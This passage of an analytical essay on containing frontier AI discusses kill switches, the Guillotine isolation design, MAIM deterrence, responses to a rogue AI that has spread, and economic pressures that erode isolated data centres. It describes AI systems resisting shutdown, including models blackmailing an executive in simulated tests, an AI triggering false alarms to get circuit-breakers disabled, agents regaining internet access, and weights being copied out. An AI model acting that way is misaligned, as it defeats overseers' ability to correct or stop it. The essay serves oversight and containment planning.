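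An easier precaution is to separate the jobs. Guards and the staff who approve transfers out of the site don't need to talk to the model, so the operator can deny them access to it. Researchers need access to the model but not the power to open the gate or copy the weights. The operator can also keep personnel files and private messages away from the model. In simulated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, several models used what they found in a fictional executive's email to blackmail him when he planned to shut them down.

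## Making the site destroyable in time

An operator who fears that an AI system will resist being switched off needs a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation. Some proposals therefore require a site that can be destroyed in an emergency, whether by the operator or by a rival government. The operator knows where the weights are and can install the means of destruction in advance, but a rival has to learn of the emergency from abroad and then get past the site's defences. A site that the operator can easily destroy may be very hard for a rival to destroy, so a proposal should state who would destroy it.

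### Six levels of isolation

Guillotine is the most detailed design for an operator. Mickens and colleagues would run the model on its own processors, which could reach the outside world only through a second set of processors that the model cannot inspect or change. The supervising processors could pause the model, read its memory or switch it off. People would control them from a console on a private connection and could set any of six levels:

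| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally through monitored channels | – |
| Probation | The operator restricts what goes in or out, or records more of it | Change the settings |
| Severed | Nothing goes in or out, but the chips stay on so that investigators can read their memory | Change the settings |
| Offline | All the processors lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables | Reconnect them |
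| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables | Replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the chips, cables and cooling | Build a new site |

Guillotine is a proposal from a 2025 research workshop that needs processors with features current ones lack. Mickens and colleagues largely leave it to others to design the alarm for detecting misbehavior by the model. They designed Guillotine for finished models, so a model could do harm during training, before these protections applied.

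Seven administrators would share control of the console. Any three could move the model to a stricter level, but relaxing the isolation would take five. The supervising software could tighten the isolation by itself but never loosen it. An AI system trying to get its isolation relaxed would have to win over five administrators. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, because any three who remained loyal could still order one.

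The low threshold also makes it easier to find enough people at night. If each administrator has an even chance of answering within ten minutes, at least three will answer 77 per cent of the time, but at least five will answer only 23 per cent of the time. However, the low threshold also makes mistakes more likely. If each administrator has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting for a stricter level, independently of the others, three or more will do so 2.6 per cent of the time and five or more only 0.02 per cent.

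Mickens and colleagues apply the three-vote rule to every tightening, including destroying the building. Three votes seem too few for something nobody can undo. An operator could keep that threshold for the reversible levels and require five votes for destruction. Three corrupted administrators could then block destruction, but the other four could still take the model offline.

The console and the supervising processors would also exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If either side stopped receiving it, the model would go offline automatically. An intruder who cut the line would therefore shut the model down instead of freeing it. The heartbeat would not protect against an AI system that took over the supervising software and kept sending the signal.

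The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a similar system. Equipment on the sea floor was supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if it lost contact with the rig. In April 2010 the well blew out and gas exploded on board. A crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button about seven minutes after the first explosion, but it did not work. The automatic system did not seal the well either, and oil flowed for 87 days. Investigators found faulty wiring and a weak battery in the automatic system's controls, and concluded that the pipe had bent partly out of the path of the blades.

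Mickens and colleagues want regulators to inspect the cutting and burning equipment in person. The Deepwater Horizon disaster suggests that inspectors should also watch it work under realistic conditions. An operator can test a cable cutter on a spare cable every month, but can hardly test whether a fire would destroy the whole site.

### Power, cables and hardware

| Action | Speed | Reversible? | Cost of a false alarm | What remains |
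|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the network cables | Under a second | Yes, in minutes with a switch or hours with a blade | An interruption for outside users | The model, still running inside |
| Cutting the power | Under a second, if the switch is in the right place | Yes, usually within hours | Work done since the last save | The weights, on drives |
| Erasing the encryption keys | Seconds | No, unless someone has spare keys | The model | The chips, and any unencrypted copy |
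| Destroying the hardware | Minutes to hours | No | The site | Possibly some of the data |

Disconnecting the site from the grid might leave the chips running for days, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards, so the emergency switch has to sit between the batteries and the chips. Many data centres already have such a switch in case of fire, and people sometimes press it by accident.

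An accidental shutdown during training would do fairly little harm. In 2024, faults interrupted Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Developers save the model regularly for this reason. Cutting the network cables does even less harm and preserves the evidence in the chips' memory, so it makes sense as the first response, with a power cut to follow if the model is damaging something inside the site.

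Destroying hardware is slower and less certain. Engineers recovered about 99 per cent of the data from a hard drive that fell to earth when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had well under an hour to destroy the secrets on board and had not been properly trained to do it. They poured coffee into disk drives and used an axe on other equipment. A Navy inquiry judged it very likely that China had obtained material that survived.

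An operator who keeps the weights encrypted can instead erase the keys. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies at other sites, without burning anything. But the chips survive, so whoever takes over the building could run a different model on them.

Once the power is off and the cables are cut, the model can do nothing, so destroying the site adds little protection against escape. It adds more if the switches have failed, if an army is about to seize the building, or if nobody trusts the operator to leave the model switched off. A proposal for a destroyable site should explain which of these cases it is for, because a good switch is much cheaper and easier to use.

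Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as a group of AI agents whose interactions get out of hand. These act automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. For a system that deliberately works against the people containing it, he prefers a planned series of stronger steps, which people authorise and keep in place until they have removed the threat. He worries that such a system will adapt, and might, for example, set off harmless alarms until the staff disabled the circuit-breaker.

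However, waiting for authorisation gives the same adversary time to copy itself. A sensible compromise is to automate the reversible steps in both cases and require human approval for the irreversible ones. The operator should treat repeated false alarms as a possible attack instead of lowering the sensitivity.

### Leaving the destruction to a rival state

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival governments to do the destroying. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the cold-war balance in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought a devastating reply. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

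1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by finding a defence against nuclear missiles.
2. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing.

The sabotage would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating such attacks. They present MAIM as a description of what states already have the means and motive to do, and they advise on how to keep it stable.

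Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that states avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. They also advise building data centres in remote places, which is meant to spare cities, not to contain an AI system. This advice assumes that the site will stay vulnerable.

A buried data centre could create that problem. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest sites take up too much space and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Building underground is also slower, which would give a rival more time to notice the digging and attack. A desert compound visible to satellites has a similar weakness, because a country that moved its whole effort there would give its enemies a single target.

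MAIM therefore conflicts with containment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage each other's projects. An air gap and careful vetting would make spying and cyberattacks harder. A rival that could no longer quietly corrupt a training run might have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. Anyone who cites MAIM to support a sealed site should explain how the rival would see inside it.

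### Would the threat work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Its 2025 paper *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has difficulty meeting most of them. One problem is that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. A developer who discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier save, and even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but did not end it.

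A state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, may put up with a delay. The rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of war. In a related objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep it.

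Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that carried on would have to divert money from research to protection. Ignoring early, mild sabotage would also reveal how far it meant to go. Rivals could reserve their strongest threats for the riskiest methods, especially research done entirely by AI systems, and so push developers towards safer ones. These are reasonable arguments for slowing a race down, but they do not show that a rival could permanently disable a site, which is what a destroyable site is supposed to allow.

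Detection may be the harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less equipment than they expected. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack.

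Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI adds that this is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think rivals would have time to react, since most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They argue that a warning can work even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

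The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas automated research looks like any other use of a data centre from the outside. Even OpenAI took eleven days in July 2026 to notice that its agents had regained internet access, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

The threat would also become less effective as algorithms and chips improve, because a dangerous project will need fewer machines and be easier to hide. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips, because both are easier to see. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience as an alternative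 to threats of preventive war.

### What the drones in the Gulf destroyed

No state is publicly known to have bombed a frontier AI project, but Iranian drones damaged three ordinary Amazon data centres in March 2026. The two sites in the Emirates took direct hits, while a drone that landed nearby damaged the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The research firm Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

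Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that a single failure will not stop the whole region. The attack put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service on the same day. Part of the disruption came from the emergency response. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* reports that the authorities cut power to a cluster of data centres after a fire. Amazon at first expected the power to be off for at least a day, then warned that recovery would be prolonged. Some sites were still out of service in September.

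The strikes therefore support the claim that a state can disable a data centre for months without unusual weapons. They give less reason to think that an attack would destroy a model, because most customers in the Emirates moved their work elsewhere, and an AI developer with a backup could do the same. If the data survives elsewhere, the attack delays the project by about as long as it takes to find more chips.

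The attacks also interrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). A government would hesitate to destroy a site that its own banks relied on, and an enemy might choose the site for that reason. A site meant to be destroyable should run nothing that the public needs.

### Three conditions that must all hold

Destroying a site stops an AI system from spreading only if the alarm comes before a copy leaves, someone gives the order in time, and no usable copy exists elsewhere. Suppose the alarm comes early enough half the time, the order follows in time in half of those cases, and there is then an 80 per cent chance that no other copy exists. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

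| Situation | Alarm in time | Order in time | No other copy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Better monitoring | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Better monitoring and orders agreed in advance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% |
| The same, but the model probably also runs elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4% |

The calculation also depends on the means of destruction working, and Deepwater Horizon shows that they may not. Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because an AI system that can hide from the monitors is probably also better at hiding a copy. Each estimate has to take account of the conditions before it.

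Limiting how fast data can leave the site allows more time for the alarm to sound. In the eleven days that OpenAI needed in July, a link capped at 1 megabit per second could have carried about 6 per cent of a two-terabyte model, while a 10-gigabit link could have carried almost 600 copies. A heavily compressed copy might have got out even with the cap, so an operator who relies on destroying the site needs a very tight cap as well as a fast alarm.

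#### Giving the order

People hesitate to stop something even when they would lose little by stopping. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about a test and let the test continue, although pausing it would have lost them very little. Destroying a one-gigawatt site would cost roughly $50 billion, including the chips.

False alarms make the hesitation reasonable. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years and a false alarm happens once a month. Over ten years there will be 120 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm has less than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Even if destruction always worked, destroying the site at every alarm would make financial sense only if a real escape did more than about $6 trillion of damage.

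Switching the site off is far easier to justify than destroying it. If the $50 billion site lasts five years, each hour offline wastes about $1.1 million. Shutting it down for four hours at each of the 120 false alarms would cost about $550 million, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of destroying the site once by mistake. The operator can use each shutdown to find out whether the alarm is real.

A plan for destroying an AI site should also make clear who can give the order, so that it doesn't depend on somebody disobeying an instruction. During the Fukushima disaster, workers began pumping seawater into the first reactor, which cooled it but would ruin it for good. A senior executive told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved. Yoshida pretended to agree and kept pumping.

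American rocket ranges handle this better. Safety officers who do not work for the rocket's owner set limits on its path before launch and can destroy it if it crosses them. Many rockets now track their own position and destroy themselves automatically if they cross the limits. The method still depends on the equipment. In April 2023 the destruct charges on SpaceX's first Starship fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. An AI operator could copy the independent officer and the limits agreed in advance. The clear line on a map would be harder to copy, because no instrument measures an AI system's intentions as reliably as radar measures a rocket's position.

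#### Finding every copy

Developers normally have business reasons to keep more than one copy of a model. They keep backups so that a fire does not destroy months of training. If they train a model across several sites, more than one site may hold a full set of weights. Once they start selling the model, they usually run it in many data centres, some owned by other companies. A destroyable site therefore suits a model that its developer has not yet released, and offers almost no protection once the model is in general use.

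How much a backup copy matters depends on the threat. If the danger is that the AI system will escape, an encrypted backup in a vault is fairly safe as long as the operator controls the vault and can choose never to run the model again. The same backup would defeat a rival state's attack, because the owner could restart the project with new chips. It would also be a weakness if the owner were the danger.

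An operator could store the backup in a second building on the same site, where it would survive an ordinary fire but not the deliberate destruction of the whole site. Alternatively, the operator could keep encrypted backups anywhere and hold the only keys at the site, so that destroying the site would make the backups unreadable. A model that could run only on particular chips would offer similar protection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives that idea its lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning it lacks even a working prototype.

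Shutting down the site is still useful against a system that is acting on other computers but has not copied itself to them. If an agent breaks into a company's servers while its weights remain on the developer's chips, cutting power to those chips stops the agent. Any ordinary malware it left behind would keep running, but the model could no longer direct it.

### If a copy has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about a system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, found that none of his three global options was likely to be reliable. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but thinks they would probably be better wherever the authorities knew the targets.

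The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. A single weapon produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

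The pulse might still fail to disable the AI system's hardware. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse's strength about tenfold, and many data centres are built similarly. The power grid is more exposed, so people might lose electricity, communications and medical care while the AI system kept running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

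Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet, and he describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Withdrawing the routes.** The largest network companies tell other networks how to reach them. If they all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up routes of its own.
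- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored records expired, but software can use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cutting the connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, link the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some.

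Even the most successful of these measures would only stop the system from spreading or coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find and delete its copies. Both are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. In *Import AI 436*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objects that such programs would have to be clever enough to compete with the rogue system. A government that already had an equally capable AI system it could trust would start from a much better position.

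Copies that are not running may be the hardest to remove. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave them on many devices and restart when the emergency measures ended. A government might therefore have to keep networks or power stations switched off until it had found those copies, leaving hospitals and food suppliers without power or network access. He recommends preparing essential services for such a shutdown now, partly because leaders will be more willing to order one if they expect the public to get through it.

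## What isolation costs and what wears it away

Some of the largest AI data centres are already far from any city, because their developers could get electricity and land there. Developers want a gigawatt of power within a few years, cheap flat ground, fibre-optic cable, quick permits and neighbours who will not block the project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks 99 large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, finds many new ones clustered near power infrastructure and fibre networks in the American Midwest and South. The table shows the three data centres with the most server power in late November 2026, and one that Meta is building in Louisiana.

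| Site | Server power | Nearest towns | Source of power | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | Inside Memphis, a city of about 600,000 | Gas turbines and the grid | SpaceX, for its Grok models |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Beside a town of about 2,000; South Bend is about 15 miles away | The grid | Anthropic, over Amazon's network |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | On the edge of Abilene, a city of about 130,000 | Gas on the site, and the grid | OpenAI, over Oracle's network |
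| Hyperion, Louisiana | Under construction; 2,064 MW projected for late 2029 | Farmland between Rayville and Delhi; Monroe is about 30 miles away | New gas plants and solar farms | Meta |

The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80 per cent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Hyperion is the most remote of the four. Its site covers 2,250 acres, much of which Louisiana acquired in 2006 hoping to attract a car factory, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* reports that the land was cheap, the local utility was willing to build power plants, and the state rewrote its zoning laws and offered a tax exemption. Meta has since agreed to pay for seven more gas plants and about 240 miles of high-voltage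 lines, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s data center boom reaches new heights* (2026). Consolidated Edison wanted a reactor in the middle of New York in 1962 partly to avoid paying for power lines, but power is now so scarce that an AI developer will pay for them.

A site can generate its own electricity and still depend on outside data links. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven US sites that OpenAI is developing with Oracle and SoftBank, including one about 70 miles from Austin, Texas. At least three will burn gas on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection. All seven will serve OpenAI, whose engineers mostly work in San Francisco and will need a network to use the chips.

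### Local votes and federal land

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, so the results are poor evidence of what people think about an AI system escaping.

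The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the measure would not have affected a data centre the city had already approved, and that the mayor disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centres. If 400 staff and guards at a remote site settled in a town like Harwood, they could nearly equal in number the 430 people who voted, and the operator's employees would then help decide what the town allowed.

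Opposition in towns gives developers another reason to look for empty land, but rural counties and states can also refuse. Texas has more of the sites that Epoch AI tracks than any other state. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

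The federal government is offering its own land for data centres, including sites it once set aside for dangerous work. The Department of Energy is negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The site covers 310 square miles, so if it were circular, its centre would be about ten miles from the fence. The department has also chosen a developer for a $100 billion campus at a closed uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). However, Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department is not accepting the proposals it invited for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another nuclear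 site.

In November the Army offered companies 25-year leases at nine bases. Three of them, Tooele in Utah, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and Blue Grass in Kentucky, held chemical weapons for decades. Eric Schmidt's forecast of powerful computers on an army base with their own power source looks closer to coming true, but these would be commercial data centres. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) describes conditions on electricity and water. The Army will reject any data centre proposed without a power plant, and the site must be able to restore its power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. These requirements suit a base, but they do not suit an operator who may need to cut the power quickly.

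### Overseas and in orbit

Other countries are competing to attract data centres by offering plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. In May 2025 the United States announced agreements to build frontier AI sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from a project that Google's charitable arm supports, points out that answering customers' requests works better from nearby data centres, whereas training depends much less on location. Training is therefore both the easiest part of the work to isolate and the easiest to send abroad.

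A site abroad is also subject to the host country's government. Brookings warns that a host country may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and that a country with many such sites gains leverage over American decisions. The host of an isolated site could also decide who enters and whether anyone may cut the power. The developer's own government would almost certainly need the host's consent to send inspectors, and especially to order the building destroyed.

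Satellites would be the most remote sites. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). So far there are only small demonstrations, including a Google test satellite launched on 1 October (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*).

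Forecasts for orbital data centres differ widely. *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects a large deployment by 2028, while an official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) expects one in the mid-2030s. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, thinks orbital data centres are "highly unlikely" to be practical in the next decade or two. Cooling is a major obstacle because space has no air to carry heat away. A satellite needs large panels to radiate the heat, and GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) notes that this does not cool computers efficiently.

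An orbiting data centre would be out of reach of burglars and disloyal technicians, but it could not have an air gap. Nobody can carry a drive up to it, so every question, answer and software repair has to travel by radio or laser. The link would also have to be permanent, because an operator who cut it could no longer tell the satellite to shut down.

### What isolated training would cost

How much a developer gives up by isolating a model depends on whether the isolation ends when training does. A developer could train and test a model at a closed site, then move the finished weights to ordinary data centres and sell access, but isolation would protect the model only until the move. Isolated deployment would keep the weights at the closed site permanently, and the developer would lose most of its customers.

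The main expense of isolated training is slower work on very costly equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, while the projection in its *Meta Hyperion* comes to about $38 billion. The example below uses the higher figure and assumes that the chips last five years and everything else fifteen, and that the owner pays 8 per cent interest on an average of half the original price.

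| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $30 billion ÷ 5 | $6.0 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $14 billion ÷ 15 | $0.9 billion |
| Interest | 8% of $22 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | | $8.7 billion |

This comes to about $725 million a month, or $24 million a day. Nobody has published a measurement of how much isolation slows the work, but assuming 20 per cent, it would waste $145 million a month, or $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would have cost about $260 million on a site of this size if the chips had stood idle. OpenAI could give its chips other work, but a closed site would have less other work to give them.

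Guards cost little compared with the equipment. Fifty guards at $150,000 a year each would cost $7.5 million, which is what the equipment costs in about eight hours. A manager who wants to save money would therefore save far more by removing steps that make the researchers wait, such as an approval for each transfer or a search of each visiting engineer, than by dismissing guards.

Delay also reduces sales. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That was up 47 per cent from the previous quarter, or about 14 per cent a month. If a late model set this growth back by one month, the company would earn roughly $700 million less each month for as long as the growth and the lag lasted. This is probably near the upper limit, because some of the growth would have come from existing models.

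### What isolated deployment would cost

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month, nearly forty times the $145 million that slower training would waste at a one-gigawatt site. A large developer uses several gigawatts, so this comparison understates the waste a little, but the difference would still be large. A closed site could keep some customers. Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4 served American intelligence agencies, and a developer could sell checked drug designs or mathematical proofs. These sales would not replace the revenue from millions of people who want an answer within seconds.

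Neither company can afford to give up much income. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and losing another 4 per cent of its revenue at the same costs would have more than doubled that loss. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. A commercial developer in this position could perhaps pay for isolated training, but it would need a different source of money to keep its best models isolated permanently.

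### Six pressures on a closed site

Isolation is likely to weaken through a series of exceptions, each made for a good reason. An inspector who knows where the first exceptions will probably appear can look for them there.

| Pressure | Likely first exception | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | A trial link for one trusted customer | Does traffic rise and fall with office hours? Do sales records mention the model? |
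| Use inside the company | A remote login for programmers at head office | Does the company's main code store contain work by a model that should be isolated? |
| Training across several sites | A private cable to a second campus | Did the training run need more computing power than the site's chips could supply? |
| Hiring | Remote access for one researcher who will not move | Does everyone who works on the model appear in the gate records? |
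| Investors' expectations | A shorter period of isolated testing | Did managers fix the release date before testing began? |
| Rivals who do not isolate | A rule that permits exceptions once a rival catches up | Does each change to the rules cite new evidence about safety, or only about competitors? |

An ordinary data centre can switch its chips from training to serving customers when demand is high. At a closed site, the chips may stand idle between training runs while customers wait elsewhere. A tight data cap on a trial link to those customers would guard only against theft and not against the model's escape, though the link would look harmless.

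A model inside a closed site can help with the company's own work only if the company brings its code and research in and carries the results out by hand. The company gains more from connecting a more capable model, so the pressure to connect is greatest for the models that most need isolating. The public would be unlikely to notice such a connection, since internal use produces no new product or customer complaints.

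**Several sites.** A closed site that opens as the world's largest will not remain so for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate the record would be four times as high after 20 months. The owner would have to expand the site, accept smaller training runs or connect it to another site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the industry is already increasingly interested in connecting sites, and describes groups of Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio.

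In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange the changes to the weights and average them to keep the copies identical. Without compression, the changes take up about as much space as the weights. Exchanging them hourly for a two-terabyte model would require about 4.4 gigabits per second in each direction, and a thief who controlled that link could steal a full copy of the model every hour. Engineers can compress the changes or exchange them less often, but a 1-megabit-per-second cap would still be thousands of times too slow for hourly exchanges. Even with the encrypted links that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows, the second site would need the same guards, vetting and inspections as the first, because a weakness at either site would expose both.

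Higher pay can solve part of the hiring problem. Paying 200 researchers an extra $1 million a year each to live at the site would cost $200 million, as much as the equipment costs in a little over eight days. Some would still refuse to move because of a partner's career or a child's school. If one of them were the only person who understood an urgent fault, the site's operators would find it hard to deny them a temporary remote login.

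The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are projected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Investors expect products in return. Lenders also want collateral they can sell or rent out if the borrower fails, and a site with no outside connection and built-in means of destruction is poor collateral. Lenders might ask for a spare cable into the building, to be used only after a default, so an inspector should read the loan agreements as well as the network diagrams.

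A company that isolates its models bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm publicly that the risks had changed and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to loosen their safeguards. The proposals from Ian Hogarth and the MAGIC paper would avoid this problem by banning all rivals.

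These pressures will weaken some protections more than others. A developer loses money if someone steals its weights, so it has its own reasons to maintain guards, encryption and a cap on outgoing data. But much of the harm from an escape or from dangerous advice would fall on other people. A site could therefore remain very secure against theft for years while its managers gradually gave the model more access to the outside world.

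### Why weapons sites stayed closed

Governments have kept some very expensive sites isolated for decades, longer than most technology companies last. To build the Savannah River nuclear weapons plant in the early 1950s, the US government moved about 6,000 people off the land, including the town of Ellenton. The Soviet Union housed its weapons scientists in closed cities that did not appear on public maps, and attracted them with better food and housing than other cities had. Russia still restricts entry to one of these cities, Sarov.

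The conditions were unusual, however. The government was the only legal customer for a nuclear weapon and paid for the site even if the weapons were never used. Locking a bomb in a guarded store loses no sales, because it still deters an enemy from there, whereas a model that nobody can query is worth little. The rival power also kept its weapons sites closed, so isolation didn't put either side behind. Under secrecy laws, people who talked risked long prison sentences or worse.

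Nuclear power is a useful comparison because it used much of the same science as nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly, and in 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors. The weapons plants stayed behind fences, while commercial reactors moved closer to customers as the required distances from populated areas shrank. This difference had much to do with the fact that companies were paying for the commercial reactors and wanted to sell electricity.

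Even weapons sites gave up some isolation when it became inconvenient. The government opened the town of Los Alamos to the public in 1957, though it kept guarding the laboratory. Isolation also made it easier to hide failures from the neighbours. The Department of Energy projects that the clean-up at Paducah, which includes a large area of polluted groundwater, will cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, according to the ABC News report.

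A government could isolate an AI system it wanted for spying or war, because it would value the secrecy. Paying to isolate the whole commercial frontier would be much harder. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons had a budget of roughly $25 billion a year in the mid-2020s. The four cloud companies' projected spending for 2026 is at least 24 times that, although it covers much more than frontier AI.

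### Ways to enforce isolation

| Means | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Every developer in the country | Fines or prosecution, often years later | Definitions go out of date |
| Licensing | Every developer that needs a licence | Suspension, possibly within days | The regulator may come to favour the industry |
| State ownership | The state's own project | Direct orders to the staff | The owner inspects itself |
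| Insurance | Developers that must carry cover | Higher premiums or loss of cover | Insurers have no record of losses to work from |
| International agreement | Governments that join | Protests, sanctions or withdrawal | Slow to negotiate and hard to verify |

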